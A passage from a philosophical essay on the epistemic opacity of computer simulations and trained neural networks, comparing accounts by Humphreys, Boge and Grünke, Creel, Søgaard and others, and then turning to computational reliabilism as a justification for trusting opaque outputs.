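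But checking an output takes far less work than the number of paths suggests. Each unit adds up its inputs once and passes on a single number, so the calculation uses each connection only once. There are 4 × 300 × 300 = 360,000 connections between the hidden layers, and at one multiplication a second they would take 100 hours. A physicist could therefore check most of the arithmetic behind one classification in about two and a half working weeks, though she still wouldn't know why the score was a sign of a Higgs boson. So if opacity is only a matter of too many steps, a single output of this network is not essentially opaque to human beings. She could not check the training by hand, however, because one pass through the 2.6 million training examples would take her about 30,000 years of nonstop work, even without calculating the gradients.

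Boge and Grünke also think that the distinctive opacity of networks comes from training. Scientists who build a simulation keep intervening to tune it, whereas a training program adjusts the parameters itself, perhaps over tens of thousands of passes, and the final weights don't show how the program arrived at them. The demon could repeat the whole training from the data, the initial weights and the order in which the program drew its examples, which is often random. Boge and Grünke say that people can't simply check records of the steps. That seems too strong, because a training program can save its weights as often as its designers like. Better record-keeping would supply the missing history, although nobody could read all of it.

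People can also study training without following every step. Boge and Grünke describe a 2017 experiment in which Ravid Schwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby trained small networks, with one to seven hidden layers of at most 12 units, on a yes-or-no rule for 4,096 input patterns. The experimenters tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and about the right answer. The layers gained information about the answer in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase, as if training were discarding information irrelevant to the task. Boge and Grünke find this impressive but do not claim that it holds for deep learning in general.

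They allow one possible exception to their verdict that opacity is contingent. Physicists want to know what a network has learned about the world as well as how it learned. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy particle from background events. They then reweighted the events so that a chosen quantity was spread evenly and could no longer help the networks tell the two apart. They measured performance with a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one version of the task, flattening the reconstructed mass lowered the score to about 0.5. In another, the score stayed above 0.6 until they also flattened a quantity related to the particles' angles, so the events must have held useful information about both mass and angles.

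Chang and colleagues knew which quantities to try because they had generated the data from a known physical model. If a network found an unexpected signal in real data, physicists might not know where to start. Boge and Grünke call this model-opacity. They suspect, but don't claim to have established, that no algorithm leads from a network's output to the physics behind it, in which case even the demon might be unable to find it. They compare model-opacity with Johann Balmer's 1885 formula for a pattern in spectral lines, which nobody could explain until quantum theory. The comparison suggests that model-opacity is not opacity of the computation, since Balmer's arithmetic was clear but people lacked a theory of atoms. Model-opacity would count as fundamental opacity of the network only if the relevant elements of the process included a correct theory of the world.

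### Degrees of opacity

The definitions so far make a process either opaque to someone or not. In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. A simulation becomes less opaque to a scientist as she learns more about it. It can also be more opaque to one person than to another, and some simulations are more opaque than others to the same person. He thinks essential opacity is compatible with this view. An agent can reduce the opacity of a process, but only to a lower bound set by her nature.

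His example is a pendulum. For a swing of any size, the angle θ obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the pendulum's length. San Pedro treats this as an equation for a computer to solve numerically. For small swings sin θ is close to θ, and replacing one with the other gives an equation that people can solve on paper:

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t),

where θ₀ is the starting angle. San Pedro regards this second route as fully transparent. He concludes that computer simulations are not necessarily opaque, because scientists can use expert knowledge to reduce their opacity, and in favourable cases to remove it.

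He considers the objection that someone who uses the formula is no longer running a computer simulation. He replies that "simulation" can cover the whole practice of choosing, simplifying and solving a model. He gives more weight to the worry that expert knowledge is itself opaque, so that the opacity has only moved. He doesn't discuss another problem, which is that the formula can replace the simulation only for small swings. It gives the period to within 0.2 per cent for a swing of 10 degrees to each side, but for a swing of 90 degrees the true period is about 18 per cent longer than the formula gives.

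San Pedro could have reached his conclusion more directly. A person with a calculator could probably work through a hundred small time steps of the original equation in a day. Humphreys said that the computations in "most simulations" are too fast and complex for people to reproduce, so his claim allows for small simulations that people can reproduce. The pendulum simulation was therefore never a good candidate for essential opacity.

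San Pedro leaves open how to measure degrees of opacity, but Beisbart at least says what they consist in. On his account, a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its typical outcomes arise. He has in mind scientists who have built, say, a simulation and have just run it for the first time. Calling a method opaque without qualification means that this difficulty exceeds a standard set by the context. Beisbart objects to defining opacity as a lack of knowledge, since people may lack knowledge when nothing stands in their way, and to defining it as the impossibility of knowing, since nobody could then overcome it.

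Beisbart supports this with the case of Susan, a super-scientist who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may know that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step without grasping that it did so because of the values of three variables one step earlier. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of those values had been different. The demon would have the same problem if it only checked the steps. Boge and Grünke admit that running an algorithm is not the same as understanding it, but they expect the demon's powers to give it an excellent basis for understanding. For instance, it could rerun the simulation with any change and see the effect at once. Such reruns take people much longer. Beisbart cites a figure of about four hours of processor time to simulate one month with a low-resolution version of the Met Office model. At that rate, one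 altered run from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days of processor time.

He thinks it is not too difficult to know why the climate model gives a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres. A scientist can cite the initial state, the model's equations and the evidence that the program solves them well enough. Understanding why is much harder, because she would have to say how the result would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what change would give 0.32 metres. The exclusive-or network is easy to understand in this sense. We can see, for example, why the input (1, 1) would give 1 if the last weight were −1 instead of −2.

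Beisbart leaves open how far machine learning is more opaque than simulation, but his account suggests one way it could be. The Higgs classifier has no equations about collisions to cite, only weights, so even knowing why a score came out as it did is difficult. A physicist could explain the score at the level of the computation, by citing the weights and the arithmetic. Beisbart considers explanations at this level too detailed for anyone to know in the case of simulations, but the 100-hour calculation suggests that she could know one for a small network. She would still learn very little from it about how the score would change if the collision had been different in some physically interesting way.

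### How much of the dispute is verbal

Humphreys calls large simulations essentially opaque because no human being can work through the steps. Boge and Grünke agree that no human being can, but they call the opacity contingent because the demon could. Humphreys implied that the demon could when he said that slowing a computation down would make it transparent, so on this point they differ only in their choice of words. The table follows Humphreys in using "essential" for opacity that no human being can overcome, and keeps "fundamental" for opacity that no possible agent could overcome.

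| Kind of opacity | Process | Who asserts it | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-dependent | Simulations | Newman, for all of their opacity; Boge and Grünke, for much of it | Humphreys, for most large simulations |
| Tool-dependent | Trained networks | Boge and Grünke, for much of the opacity of training | Nobody outright; Alvarado and Humphreys ask whether some representations are permanently unknowable |
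| Essential | Simulations | Humphreys; Durán and Formanek; Boge and Grünke, who call it contingent | Newman; San Pedro, as a claim about every simulation |
| Essential | Trained networks | Boge and Grünke, who call it contingent; Humphreys, as a possibility | Nobody outright; Schliesser doesn't rule out that language models will become easier to audit |
| Fundamental | Simulations | Alvarado, if his agent-independent opacity is to hold whatever an agent's powers | Boge and Grünke |
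| Fundamental | Trained networks | Boge and Grünke, as a speculation about the physics behind a network's success | Boge and Grünke, for the computation and the training |

Beisbart does not fit into any one row, because something can be difficult for lack of a tool or because of human limits.

Boge and Grünke also have a real disagreement with Humphreys about which elements are relevant. They count information as relevant only if it helps to justify accepting the output for some purpose, or if it gives insight into how the input leads to the output. By this standard many details of the ATLAS code are irrelevant, and a physicist could know nearly everything relevant without going through all the steps. The simulation would then be far less opaque than Humphreys claims, even on his own definition. Humphreys also doubts that, for most simulations, people can get around their limits with techniques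 they understand well enough. Boge and Grünke think the ATLAS physicists largely manage this by dividing the work and sharing the results. They concede that particle physics is a favourable case because it has controlled experiments and a solid central theory, while climate scientists have to rely largely on field observations and on models that start from quite different assumptions.

The demon does not help answer the sceptical argument, because the argument's second premise is only that no human can survey the process. If that premise is true, a physicist gains nothing from the fact that a much faster being could survey it.

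### Human nature with better instruments

We can call a process essentially opaque to human beings only if we can say which abilities belong to their nature and which belong to their equipment. Boge and Grünke hold that an agent's nature can change over time. They mention brain implants and uploaded minds as the obvious ways of overcoming that nature, dismiss these as science fiction for now, and turn to colleagues and auxiliary devices as more realistic help. But it is hard to see why it should matter whether a device is inside someone's skull or on her desk. Beisbart raises the same difficulty when he says that the relevant agent may now be a person coupled with a machine. He leaves open what opacity would mean for such an agent.

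If we count the machine as part of the agent, opacity disappears too easily. The computer that runs a climate model goes through every step, so a person together with her computer would have surveyed the simulation just by running it. Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by using a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 configurations has a certain property. According to Beisbart, Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematicians cannot survey the proof. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed it with a computer's help. We can use "survey" as Teller does, but then surveying a proof no longer implies that any person knows its steps.

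It seems better to ask what the person knows after using the instrument. A debugger can show her any intermediate value, and a diagram can show her how a program's modules depend on each other. She used the symmetry argument for Rule 90 to work out the centre cell of row 1,000,000 without computing the rows before it. In each case she learns more about why the result arises. If a second program merely reports "no errors found", she may have good reason to believe the report, but she knows no more about the steps than before.

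The distinction between essential and contingent opacity can still hold as instruments improve, as long as we say which instruments we mean. A process may be essentially opaque to someone with pencil and paper but not to someone with a debugger and a good diagram. Even with better instruments, a person has limited time and memory to take in what they show, so an instrument for understanding a very large computation has to summarise it without leaving out anything relevant. In a well-built simulation, the modules that people designed are a natural starting point for such a summary, but in a trained network someone first has to find parts worth summarising. Facts about human nature don't determine whether such parts exist.

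## The view that opacity has several dimensions

Humphreys, Newman, and Boge and Grünke disagree about how far anyone could overcome the opacity of a computation. Other authors think we should first ask who doesn't know what about the computation. A patient, a doctor and an engineer may all call the same program opaque although each lacks different knowledge about it, and a remedy for one may not help the others.

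Suppose a company trained a network on 200,000 chest X-rays from patients with and without tumours, and a hospital uses it to give every new X-ray a score between 0 and 1. Computing one score takes four billion multiplications, which is ordinary for an image network but would take a person about 127 years at one per second. The network gives one patient's scan a score of 0.9, and her doctor wants to know whether to believe the score and what it means.

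### Who lacks the knowledge

In *How the machine ‘thinks’*, Burrell (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring. Companies and states may keep a system secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, and a machine learning system may be too large and complex even for its designers to follow. Creel (*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*) quotes Burrell as tracing the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

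These forms need different remedies. Burrell, quoted by DataEthics.eu, recommends a mixture of regulation or audits, open-source alternatives, public education and more awareness among programmers. If a court made the company publish the X-ray network's weights, the network would no longer be secret. But a doctor who can't program still wouldn't understand it, and the company's own engineers still couldn't say why this scan scored 0.9. A system can also be secret without being hard to understand. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. It is proprietary, but its documentation indicates that it isn't too complex to follow.

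Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, extend the list to eight sources and suggest remedies for each. The sources include lost knowledge, as when the last programmers who know COBOL retire while businesses still run on it, and dependence on colleagues whose work one can't assess. To find the source in a particular case, Mann and colleagues suggest asking first whether somebody is hiding the system, and then whether the relevant experts understand it. If the experts do, the problem probably lies in the users' skills, knowledge or tools.

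Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, also classifies cases by who is ignorant, but he focuses on the reasons that people owe each other. Someone whose bank refuses her a credit card wants a justification, not just a causal explanation. He calls the opacity shallow if the bank could find the reasons but doesn't give them, standard if the experts can't find them either, and deep if experts could not know the answer even with the best efforts.

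Müller's cases of deep opacity concern what people might learn from a body of data. Hospitals normally discard almost all the monitoring data from premature babies. Researchers who analysed such data found signs of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms appeared. Müller argues that we can know what one method finds in one dataset, but not what future methods will find, or what someone could learn by combining the dataset with another. A hospital therefore can't honestly guarantee that its anonymised X-rays will stay anonymous, and its patients can't give properly informed consent to releasing the images.

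This differs from the opacity of a computation because it doesn't concern any particular process. It counts as essential because no human being could give the answer, but it is not fundamental in Boge and Grünke's sense, since a being who knew every future method and dataset could. Müller's remedy is to change the data instead of learning more about them. In one method, each person in a survey tosses a coin and answers truthfully on heads and yes or no at random on tails. If 30 per cent of them have a disease, about 40 per cent will say yes (half of 30 plus half of 50). Researchers can calculate the 30 per cent from this result without knowing which answers were honest.

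### Which part of the computation

Creel considers only the opacity that competent people face, leaving aside secrecy and lack of skill. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

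One reason to distinguish these levels is that different errors show up at each. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists hadn't known about, even though cosmologists knew what the packages had to calculate. Other errors come from the hardware or the data rather than the algorithm or the code. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and only someone who knows the state of the hardware and the stored data can find the damage. If a scanner in the hospital saved its images with black and white reversed, the X-ray network would produce worthless scores even with perfect code.

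Creel holds that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. She therefore rejects Humphreys's idea that people who can break a program into acceptable steps will thereby understand its algorithm. Someone who follows one route through a program may learn very little about the rest, for instance if that route leads straight to an error message. Creel describes LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum. For a diagnostic system, LIME might list sneezing, headache and lack of fatigue as the main factors behind a diagnosis of flu. The system never used such a list, so the list would be little help to an engineer looking for a fault in the code. A doctor can use it, though a log of every step would be useless to her.

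Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, divide an algorithm into its input, procedure and output, because those are the elements in the standard textbook description of an algorithm. They observe that Humphreys doesn't explain what knowledge is, and they put justification in its place. An algorithm is opaque to an agent at a time if she then lacks a justification for at least one of the three parts. In a slightly simplified version of their notation,

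O ↔ ¬K(input) ∨ ¬□(procedure) ∨ ¬B(output)

where K means that she knows the data, □ that she has evidence for the procedure, and B that she believes the output. Their own example is a face-recognition network, but it carries over to scans. The doctor may not know which X-rays the company used for training. She may not know what a convolution is (an operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image). Or the score may contradict a biopsy.

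Kubyshkina and Petrolo build small models to show that each condition can fail alone. In one model, the agent considers four possible situations. The data are present in only three, so she doesn't know the input. But she has evidence that narrows the possibilities to three situations that all contain the procedure, and the output is true in all four, so the algorithm is opaque to her only because of its input.

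The condition on outputs can make a network count as opaque even when nothing about it is hidden. The exclusive-or network gives a wrong answer for (1, 1) when its last weight is −1, and we know exactly why, but by this definition the network is then opaque to us. The condition also makes part of the sceptical argument true by definition. If lacking a justification for an output is itself a form of opacity, nobody could be justified in believing an output that is opaque in this way. To ask whether people need to know the procedure to be justified in believing the output, we have to distinguish knowing the procedure from having that justification.

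### How the network learned and what it learned

Creel admits in a note that functional transparency covers two algorithms in machine learning, the one that trains the model and the one the model has learned. Boge (2022) bases his account on a similar division, between how-opacity and what-opacity. How-opacity concerns the way a deep network "automatically alters the instantiated function in response to data" (Boge, quoted in Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, 2024). What-opacity concerns what the network has learned. Boge claims that what-opacity doesn't reduce to how-opacity and that only deep networks have it.

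This division seems to exist because nobody assigns meanings to a network's weights, the way physicists assign one to the friction term in the equation for a damped spring. The company could have a complete record of how each weight changed during training and still not know whether a high score reflects the edge of a shadow, its density or something that radiologists have no name for. Or its engineers could discover that the network responds to edges but not know why training produced that response.

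Søgaard makes a similar distinction. A network is inference-opaque when experts can't, on inspection, say why in general it predicts a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque when they can't say how in general its parameters came from its training data. Similarly, a doctor can support a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms who had cancer.

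He then asks which properties of networks are enough to produce each kind. Networks are large, work with continuous quantities, and are nonlinear, meaning that their outputs are not just weighted sums of their inputs. Their inner units have no defined meaning, which he calls instrumentality. They also learn from small batches of data in a particular order, which he calls incrementality. He tests each property by adding it to a simple model that everyone finds transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. One of his simple models is a decision tree, a set of nested yes-or-no questions, that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. If "red" and "cylinder" each count as 1, this is exclusive-or with the answers reversed.

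The tree is nonlinear and transparent, so nonlinearity is not enough to make a model opaque. Two nonlinear steps in a row aren't much harder to follow. Let f(x) be 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and x otherwise, and let g(x) be 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15 and x otherwise. We can work out by hand that g(x) is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Søgaard rules out continuity as the source of opacity because small models that combine probabilities are also easy to follow. He rules out instrumentality because scientists constantly use quantities defined in terms of others, such as momentum, which is mass times velocity.

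That leaves size as a source of inference-opacity. We can grasp that eight positive words in a film review outweigh four negative ones, but not when there are thousands of words on each side. Size doesn't produce training-opacity, because each number in a very large model may still be a simple frequency that anyone can calculate from the data.

Incrementality does produce it. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is also its output, and is trained on two scans that look identical, although only one patient has a tumour. The desired output is 1 for the scan with the tumour and 0 for the other. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.25, each training step moves w halfway to the desired output. If w starts at 0, it ends at 0.25 when the scan with the tumour comes first, and at 0.5 when it comes last. An ordinary average would be 0.5 in either order. Someone who doesn't know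 the order can't say how the data led to a weight of 0.25.

Søgaard's result about size needs a qualification, because opacity also depends on how a model's parts are connected. A balanced decision tree with about a million end points (2^20) reaches each answer through only 20 questions. An expert couldn't keep the whole tree in mind, but she could read out those questions and explain why the tree classified a particular case as it did. Søgaard's phrase "in general" doesn't specify whether she must be able to keep the whole model in mind or explain individual classifications. The X-ray network is opaque in both respects because a large share of its weights contributes to every score.

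Ignorance of the order of the data is easy to fix, and Søgaard himself says that a network's training is inaccessible only if nobody kept the history. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* describes a harder problem. Even designers with full access to training have trouble explaining parts of it, such as "grokking", where a network starts to do well on new examples only long after it has fitted its training examples. The paper attributes this to three properties that networks share with complex natural systems. Training is sensitive to the initial weights, somewhat as a ball on the ridge of a roof may roll down either side after a tiny push. Each update affects the next, and the course of training also depends on the data. Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so the paper concludes that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. But Boge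 and Grünke's demon could replay the training with any change, so this opacity would be essential at most.

### The X-ray network in every dimension

The table uses the levels (tool-dependent, essential and fundamental) from the earlier comparison of authors. Terms share a row if they refer to roughly the same kind of ignorance.

| Dimension | Who lacks what | What would remove the lack | Level |
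|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy (Burrell); shallow opacity (Müller) | The doctor and patient lack code, weights and test results that the company has | Disclosure or an audit | Tool-dependent |
| Lack of technical skill (Burrell) | The doctor can't read the code even if she has it | Training, or an engineer's help | Tool-dependent |
| Input (Kubyshkina and Petrolo) | The doctor doesn't know whose scans the company used for training | A description of the training data | Tool-dependent |
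| Structural (Creel) | The engineers don't know whether the code performs the calculation they intended | Code maps, tests or a second implementation | Tool-dependent |
| Run (Creel) | The hospital doesn't know whether the scanner, file and computer were in order | Logs and hardware checks | Tool-dependent |
| Scale and complexity (Burrell); functional (Creel); inference-opacity (Søgaard); standard opacity (Müller) | The engineers can't say why this scan scored 0.9 | A short summary that keeps everything relevant, if there is one | Essential for the full arithmetic; open for a summary |
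| How it learned (Boge); training-opacity (Søgaard) | The engineers can't say how the 200,000 scans led to these weights | Saved records and repeated training, in part | Tool-dependent for lost records; essential for following every update |
| What it learned (Boge) | The radiologists don't know what in the body the score reflects | Better methods, new concepts and medical research | Open; fundamental only if no possible agent could find out |
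| Output (Kubyshkina and Petrolo) | The doctor has no sufficient reason to believe the score | A biopsy, or good evidence that such scores are right | Tool-dependent |
| Deep opacity (Müller) | Nobody knows what else the scans could reveal | Nothing, though the hospital can alter or withhold the data | Essential |

Most of the rows are tool-dependent, but that doesn't mean most of the network's opacity is easy to remove. The papers divide ordinary ignorance into many categories, while several of them put everything that puzzles the engineers into one.

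### Where the taxonomies conflict

*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the algorithm and code for training deep networks as transparent, since beginners often write their own versions in a first course, but Boge and Søgaard call training opaque. These claims are mostly about different things. The rule that updates the weights from θ to θ − εg fits on one line and anyone can learn it, but nobody can tell from the rule which weights 200,000 X-rays will produce.

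It is harder to settle whether a trained network is structurally transparent. Creel says that, at least in smaller networks, people can trace every unit's response and so know how the code carries out the algorithm. They still don't know how the learned algorithm arrives at the right classification. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* infers that a trained network is opaque in its structure because it is opaque in its algorithm. This inference has some force against Creel, because she defines structural transparency as knowing how code realises an algorithm, and it is hard to see how people could know this about an algorithm they can't identify. But she also describes structural transparency as understanding how the code produces its result. If it requires only that, she can keep her three kinds of transparency independent.

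Even within one taxonomy, a discovery may not clearly belong to one category. Google researchers generated images that a network classified as dumbbells, and the dumbbells had arms attached. Creel counts this as run transparency, because it revealed that the training photographs often showed someone lifting the weight. But it also revealed part of the rule the network had learned, which would make it functional transparency. Humphreys's term "representational opacity" doesn't fit Boge's division either. According to Ratti, it covers both the content of what a network has built and the modelling work the machine has taken over from people.

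### A new kind of opacity, or complexity again

Søgaard denies that any kind of opacity is unique to deep networks. Other learning methods also produce large models, train on data in sequence and rely on variables without a defined meaning. He proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque. If so, and if what-opacity were the same as inference-opacity, only large models could have it. But he notes that the two must differ subtly if Boge is right that only deep networks have what-opacity, and he doesn't try to say how.

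Mann and colleagues offer a way to describe the difference by separating complexity from what they call foreign representation. A network may represent something familiar, such as a tree, in an unfamiliar form spread over many units. In other cases the content is unfamiliar too. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, suggests that some systems respond to patterns that mean nothing to people.

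Familiar content in an unfamiliar form does look like complexity plus a missing method. The two extra units a and b in the exclusive-or example were a case of this, since anyone who knew to subtract one from the other could read them. The more general problem, according to *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), is that people can't usually interpret a network's mathematics in terms of what it is about.

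That problem doesn't depend on size. Balmer's formula, which Boge and Grünke used as a comparison, gives the wavelengths of some of hydrogen's spectral lines, in nanometres, as

λ = 364.5 × n² / (n² − 4)

where n is a whole number above 2. For n = 3 the result is 656.1, which is the red line. The formula has only one fitted constant, but physicists still needed a theory of the atom to interpret it. So what-opacity is not just complexity, because a very small model can have it. For the same reason it isn't unique to deep networks, as Boge claims.

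Deep networks may still increase uncertainty about how a model connects with the world. Balmer knew that his formula related wavelengths to whole numbers, whereas the radiologists may not know which quantities the X-ray network relates. Mann and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to complexity and foreign representation, but Balmer's case suggests that lacking a theory can be enough to cause it.

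### Believing a score and explaining it

Doboszewski and Elder separate two worries about opaque models: that people can't tell whether the models are reliable, and that people don't gain understanding from them. To believe the score of 0.9, the doctor needs some assurance that the scanner and computer worked properly, and that her patient resembles the people whose scans the company used to test the network. Run opacity and ignorance about the data therefore directly affect whether she has reason to believe the score. Secrecy matters if it keeps the test results from her. A coding error matters less if the company tested the same code that the hospital runs, because the test measured the network's accuracy with the error included.

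She has much less need to know how the network learned. Søgaard points out that a network with the same weights could in principle arise by chance, without training, and its scores would be the same. Training matters indirectly, for example if the company tested the network on some of the scans it was trained on, which would make the results look too good.

Knowing what the network learned matters most to a researcher who wants to explain how tumours show up on X-rays. But it can also matter to the doctor, if her hospital differs from those in the test. Suppose the score partly reflects a marker that one hospital's staff put on the scans of seriously ill patients. The network could do well in a test there and badly everywhere else. Someone who knew what it had learned would see the danger in advance. Without that knowledge, the doctor's hospital could still discover the problem by testing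 the network on its own patients, but nobody there could say what had gone wrong.

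## The view that reliability justifies belief without transparency

A hospital that tests the X-ray network on its own patients can learn how often the scores are right without learning what the network responds to. Reliabilists think a belief is justified if the process that produced it is right often enough. If they are correct, the first premise of the sceptical argument is false, because a person can be justified in believing the output of a computation that nobody can survey.

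### Goldman's theory

In Goldman's process reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on how it was formed. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to false ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people tend to regard a belief as more justified the more reliable they think its source is, which counts in the theory's favour.

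For an inferred belief to be justified, Goldman requires that the beliefs it is inferred from be justified too, since good reasoning from false premises can lead to false conclusions. Similarly, a weather program will give bad forecasts from a broken thermometer's readings, however well it computes. On Goldman's account, the chain of justified beliefs has to begin with processes that don't start from other beliefs, such as perception.

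### The formula of 2018

Durán and Formanek apply this theory to simulations with few changes. Their formula for computational reliabilism amounts to this:

If a person's belief at a given time results from a reliable computer simulation, the person is justified in holding that belief at that time.

Here S is a person and p is a claim about the simulation's results. The claim can be narrow (the results point to a warmer Arctic) or broad (the results are accurate enough for their intended use). A simulation is reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

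They borrow an example from Goldman to explain why reliability matters beyond a single success. A good espresso machine and a bad one can both produce a good first cup. But suppose the next cup has a 95 per cent chance of being good if it comes from the good machine, and a 20 per cent chance if it comes from the bad one. Similarly, a simulation that was right once by luck gives no assurance that its next run will be right.

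The formula does not require S to know the steps of the computation. Her belief is justified because the simulation's results are mostly correct, and scientists can gather evidence of that without going through the steps, for example by comparing the results with measurements.

### Reasons for trusting the checks

Goldman doesn't require a believer to know that the process producing her belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too permissive for science, because the processes that are supposed to make a simulation reliable may be opaque or faulty. Schelling's model of segregation, for example, starts from a random distribution, which a program usually generates. If the program's output isn't random enough, researchers can't trust the results. Durán and Formanek also object that Goldman's theory can't explain why scientists verify their simulations.

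They therefore bring back part of the JJ-principle, on which a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified. They waive it for the simulation, so a researcher may believe the output of a reliable simulation without having to justify the simulation itself. But if she thinks a verification procedure is reliable, she has to give reasons. They call the result a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit that they can't say where it ends.

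Whether this reintroduces internalism depends on which belief the reasons must support. Durán and Formanek may mean that a researcher is justified in believing the output only if she has reasons to trust the checks. Without such reasons, she would be unjustified even if her simulation were reliable, as BonJour says of Norman the clairvoyant. This would be a mild internalism, since it requires access to evidence about the checks but not to the steps of the computation. Or they may mean that she needs reasons only for her separate belief that the checks are good. They would then agree with Goldman about the output, but their objection to him would lose its force, because he can say that scientists verify simulations to find out whether they are reliable, which is worth knowing even if justification doesn't depend on it.

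Durán and Formanek's wording fits the milder demand slightly better, but their reasons for amending Goldman fit the internalist one. This makes it more important to settle where the chain ends. Goldman can let it end with perception because he doesn't ask anyone to defend perception. Durán and Formanek can't do the same if every link needs reasons. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a more recent statement of the view, moves further towards internalism. It holds that a process's reliability gives an agent "defeasible reasons", which later evidence can override, for using the outputs in action and further deliberation. It is hard to see how a doctor could weigh such a reason against contrary evidence without being aware of the reason.

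### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek name four possible sources of a simulation's reliability. They regard verification and validation as stronger than expert knowledge, because mathematics backs those methods and experts can be idiosyncratic. They don't offer a way to measure how much each source adds.

Scientists verify a program by checking that it solves the model's equations correctly, and validate it by checking that the model fits the world well enough for its intended use. A program that computed the small-swing formula for a pendulum without error would pass verification but fail validation for large swings, because a real pendulum then takes longer to complete each swing than the formula gives. Durán and Formanek describe such procedures as external to the simulation, but verification includes checking that programmers have implemented the numerical methods correctly.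 Scientists who follow their advice therefore still examine parts of the computation, though they don't need to survey all of it.

In robustness analysis, researchers build several different models, find a result they share, and look for the common structure that produces it. Durán and Formanek describe how Marco Ajelli and colleagues compared two models of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One simulated individuals and their contacts, using detailed data about the Italian population. The other, GLEaM, divided the country into cells, linked each cell to its closest airport and assumed that people mix evenly. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in GLEaM the share of the population affected was 5 to 10 per cent larger.

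Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers have good reason to believe the models get the actual timing right. The models' agreement alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Ajelli and colleagues gave both models the same initial and boundary conditions, so an error in these could have skewed both results. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, whose account of robustness Durán and Formanek use, also holds that robustness analysis yields only a conditional claim about what happens if a system has a certain structure. Researchers need data from Italy to determine whether it has that structure.

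The third source is a history of successes and failures. Engineers who simulate a computer network can arrange it as a ring or a star, but they have no standard method for deciding which is better. They can build prototypes of both, or draw on the record of earlier projects. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good record in one domain may be unreliable in another.

Expert knowledge matters because experts choose a simulation's assumptions and decide which results are plausible. Ajelli and colleagues expected a mismatch of 5 to 10 per cent between their models because of GLEaM's assumption of even mixing, so they didn't need to treat it as a sign of a fault. But a team that rejects every unexpected result will also reject the correct ones. Experts also judge which models are relevantly similar and create the record of past successes, so the four sources aren't four independent pieces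 of evidence.

### The version for machine learning

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026; preprint 2025) extends the view to machine learning. He now says that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system produces outputs that are true, or at least scientifically valid, most of the time. To do this, it must have been designed, coded and maintained according to a range of reliability indicators.

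Durán calls this definition provisional, and it needs repair. The 2018 formula covered only beliefs that result from the simulation, and it left open whether they could be justified in ways other than reliability. Taken literally, the new definition implies that a patient is justified in believing a reliable network's finding of "no tumour" even if she believes it only because she hopes it is true. It also implies that a doctor who has confirmed an unreliable network's answer with a biopsy is not justified in believing it. Durán presumably intends neither implication, and returning to the 2018 wording would avoid both.

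Durán sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. One is technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and tests on data unlike the training data. Most of the 2018 sources are of this type. His example of failure is Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent harm when the software failed.

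Scientific practice concerns how far developers build established knowledge into a system. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a search system that uses a graph of relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. A team led by Peter Richardson used it to pick out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Durán imagines a rival system that suggests the same drug from patterns in data alone. He thinks researchers should not take this suggestion at face value, but could be justified in believing it once they had related it to what they know about the disease and clinical trials had supported it. The distinction is sensible, but it weakens his contrast between transparency and reliability, because earlier in the chapter he uses the same graph to illustrate how someone might make BenevolentAI transparent.

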